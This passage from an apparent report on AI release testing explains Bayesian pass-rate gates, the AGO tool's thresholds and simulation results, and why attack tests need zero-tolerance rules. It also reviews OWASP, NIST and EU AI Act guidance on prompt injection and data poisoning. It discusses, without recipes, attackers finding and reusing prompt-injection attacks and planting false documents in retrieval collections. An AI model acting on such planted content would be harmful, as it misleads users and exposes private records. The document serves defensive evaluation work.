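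$$p\sim\text{Beta}(1+46,\;1+4)=\text{Beta}(47,5)$$

The central 95% of this distribution runs from about 81% to 97%. The probability that the true pass rate is above 90% is only about 59%.

Zeloni and colleagues calculate such a distribution for each category of case and combine them into one rate. By default, each category is weighted by its share of the test set. This can mislead, because testers often include extra critical cases. If the assistant passes 95% of ordinary cases and 70% of critical ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a combined rate of 82.5%. If only 5% of real questions are critical, weighting by use gives 93.8%. The company should choose the weights before the test, because in this example they determine whether the version meets a 90% threshold.

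To compare versions, AGO estimates the probability $\rho$ that the new version's pass rate $p_B$ is more than a tolerated amount $\delta$ below the current version's rate $p_A$:

$$\rho=P(p_B<p_A-\delta)$$

The default tolerance is 3 percentage points. AGO blocks the new version if $\rho$ is at least 0.8 and sends it to review if $\rho$ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8. A stricter profile lowers the review threshold to 0.4. The table gives approximate results for a current version that passed 46 of 50 cases, all in one category.

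| New version's passes out of 50 | Probability that it is worse by more than 3 points | Default profile | Stricter profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.30 | Promote | Promote |
| 45 | 0.43 | Promote | Review |
| 42 | 0.76 | Review | Review |
| 41 | 0.84 | Block | Block |

This calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both versions usually answer the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues call this assumption cautious. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so the calculation overstates the uncertainty about the difference between them. They argue that the gate therefore errs towards review or blocking.

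The claim about review is partly right, but the claim about blocks is wrong. Assuming independence overstates the uncertainty, which pulls the probability towards 0.5 from either side. Suppose the new version passes 45 cases, all of which the current version also passed. Accounting for the overlap lowers the probability from 0.43 to roughly 0.30, so under the stricter profile the assumption of independence causes an extra review. But if the new version passes 42 cases, all of which the current version also passed, accounting for the overlap raises the probability from 0.76 to roughly 0.89, so the assumption leads to a review when the version should be blocked.

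With the default profile, the assumption hardly makes the gate stricter. It pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which doesn't push any over the review threshold of 0.5 but can drop some below the block threshold of 0.8. A reviewer may still stop the bad version, but a company that wants the gate to stop it automatically should compare the two versions question by question. Zeloni and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

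### How often the gate releases a worse version

Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of test runs for each of several test sizes. The current version had pass rates of 90%, 85% and 80% in three categories. The new version's rates were 5 percentage points lower, the same, or 5 points higher. For comparison, they also used a simple rule under which the new version would be released if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the current version's. The table gives the results for the stricter AGO profile.

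| True change | Cases per run | Simple rule releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 24.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 50 | 67.9% | 60.7% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 50 | 89.7% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
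| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Across all test sizes, AGO released 22% to 35% of the worse versions, compared with 29% to 42% under the simple rule. But it raised more false alarms, holding back 24% to 49% of unchanged versions, compared with 18% to 44% under the simple rule.

Zeloni and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement comes from the stricter review threshold. With the default threshold of 0.5, AGO released 30% to 44% of the worse versions, no better than the simple rule. This is unsurprising because AGO's probability reaches 0.5 at an observed drop of about 3 points, which is where the simple rule stops releasing versions. A simple rule with a smaller tolerance might have done as well as the stricter profile. AGO's probability still helps separate clear failures, which AGO blocks, from doubtful cases, which it sends to a person.

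The simulation covers only this comparison of pass rates. The rule for combining cases sends a version to review if even one case fails, and in the simulation even the current version failed about 13 cases in 100. The complete gate would almost never release a version with that many failures without human review, so the 22% to 35% overstates how many worse versions would reach users unchecked. It is unknown how many the reviewers would approve.

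Small test sets remain the main obstacle. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 660 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point drop, if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and treated the runs as independent. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question can reduce that number considerably.

### Why attack results need different rules

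An overall pass rate is a poor summary of attack tests. If 5 of 100 test cases are attempts to expose payroll records and all 5 succeed, the version can still pass 95% of its cases. The company should therefore keep attack results separate from results for ordinary questions.

A test in which every attempt fails can also miss a real weakness. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ still plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-p)^{100}=0.05$, which gives about 3%. For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

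| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to rare errors that occur without an attacker. If the one answer flagged for Gemma 4 was a false alarm, the model gave no dangerous answers to 312 questions, but its true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers thousands of medical questions would give a serious number of dangerous answers.

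For attacks, even these limits are too optimistic. They hold only if future attempts resemble the tested ones and each attempt is independent. A hundred rewordings of one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Attackers also look for an attack that works, rather than choosing at random, and can reuse it once they find it. A success rate of 0.1% among the testers' attempts could become nearly 100% for an attacker who knows which attempts succeeded.

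The most useful rule for serious harms is therefore to block the release after one confirmed success, as AGO does for signs of injection. After fixing the weakness, the testers need to try new attacks, because the old one will probably fail even if a slight variation would work. For minor harms, such as a misleading but harmless link, the company might accept a low success rate over a stated number of attempts.

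### What OWASP, NIST and the EU ask for

Official guidance recommends many of these tests but leaves the thresholds to the company. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. It recommends regular penetration tests and simulated attacks that treat the model as an untrusted user, but it doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate. It also recommends checking context relevance, grounding and answer relevance to find malicious output. Those checks can catch an answer that doesn't address the question, but an answer that repeats a falsehood planted in a document can pass all three.

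NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) comes closest to describing a release gate. It advises organizations to set minimum performance thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" deployment decisions. It also recommends checking sources and citations before release and testing resistance to prompt injection and data poisoning. It gives no values for the thresholds. NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the profile supplements, explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate.

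Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An assistant that explains the leave policy probably isn't high-risk, while a system that helps decide whom to hire or promote usually is. The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. The article sets no minimum score, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

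The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to change a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of the training data. A false page in a company's document collection fits better under the article's wording on inputs designed to make a model err, or under the general duty to resist outsiders, because the page is not training data. Under either reading, a provider of a high-risk system would do well to test for planted documents and record why it considers its thresholds appropriate.
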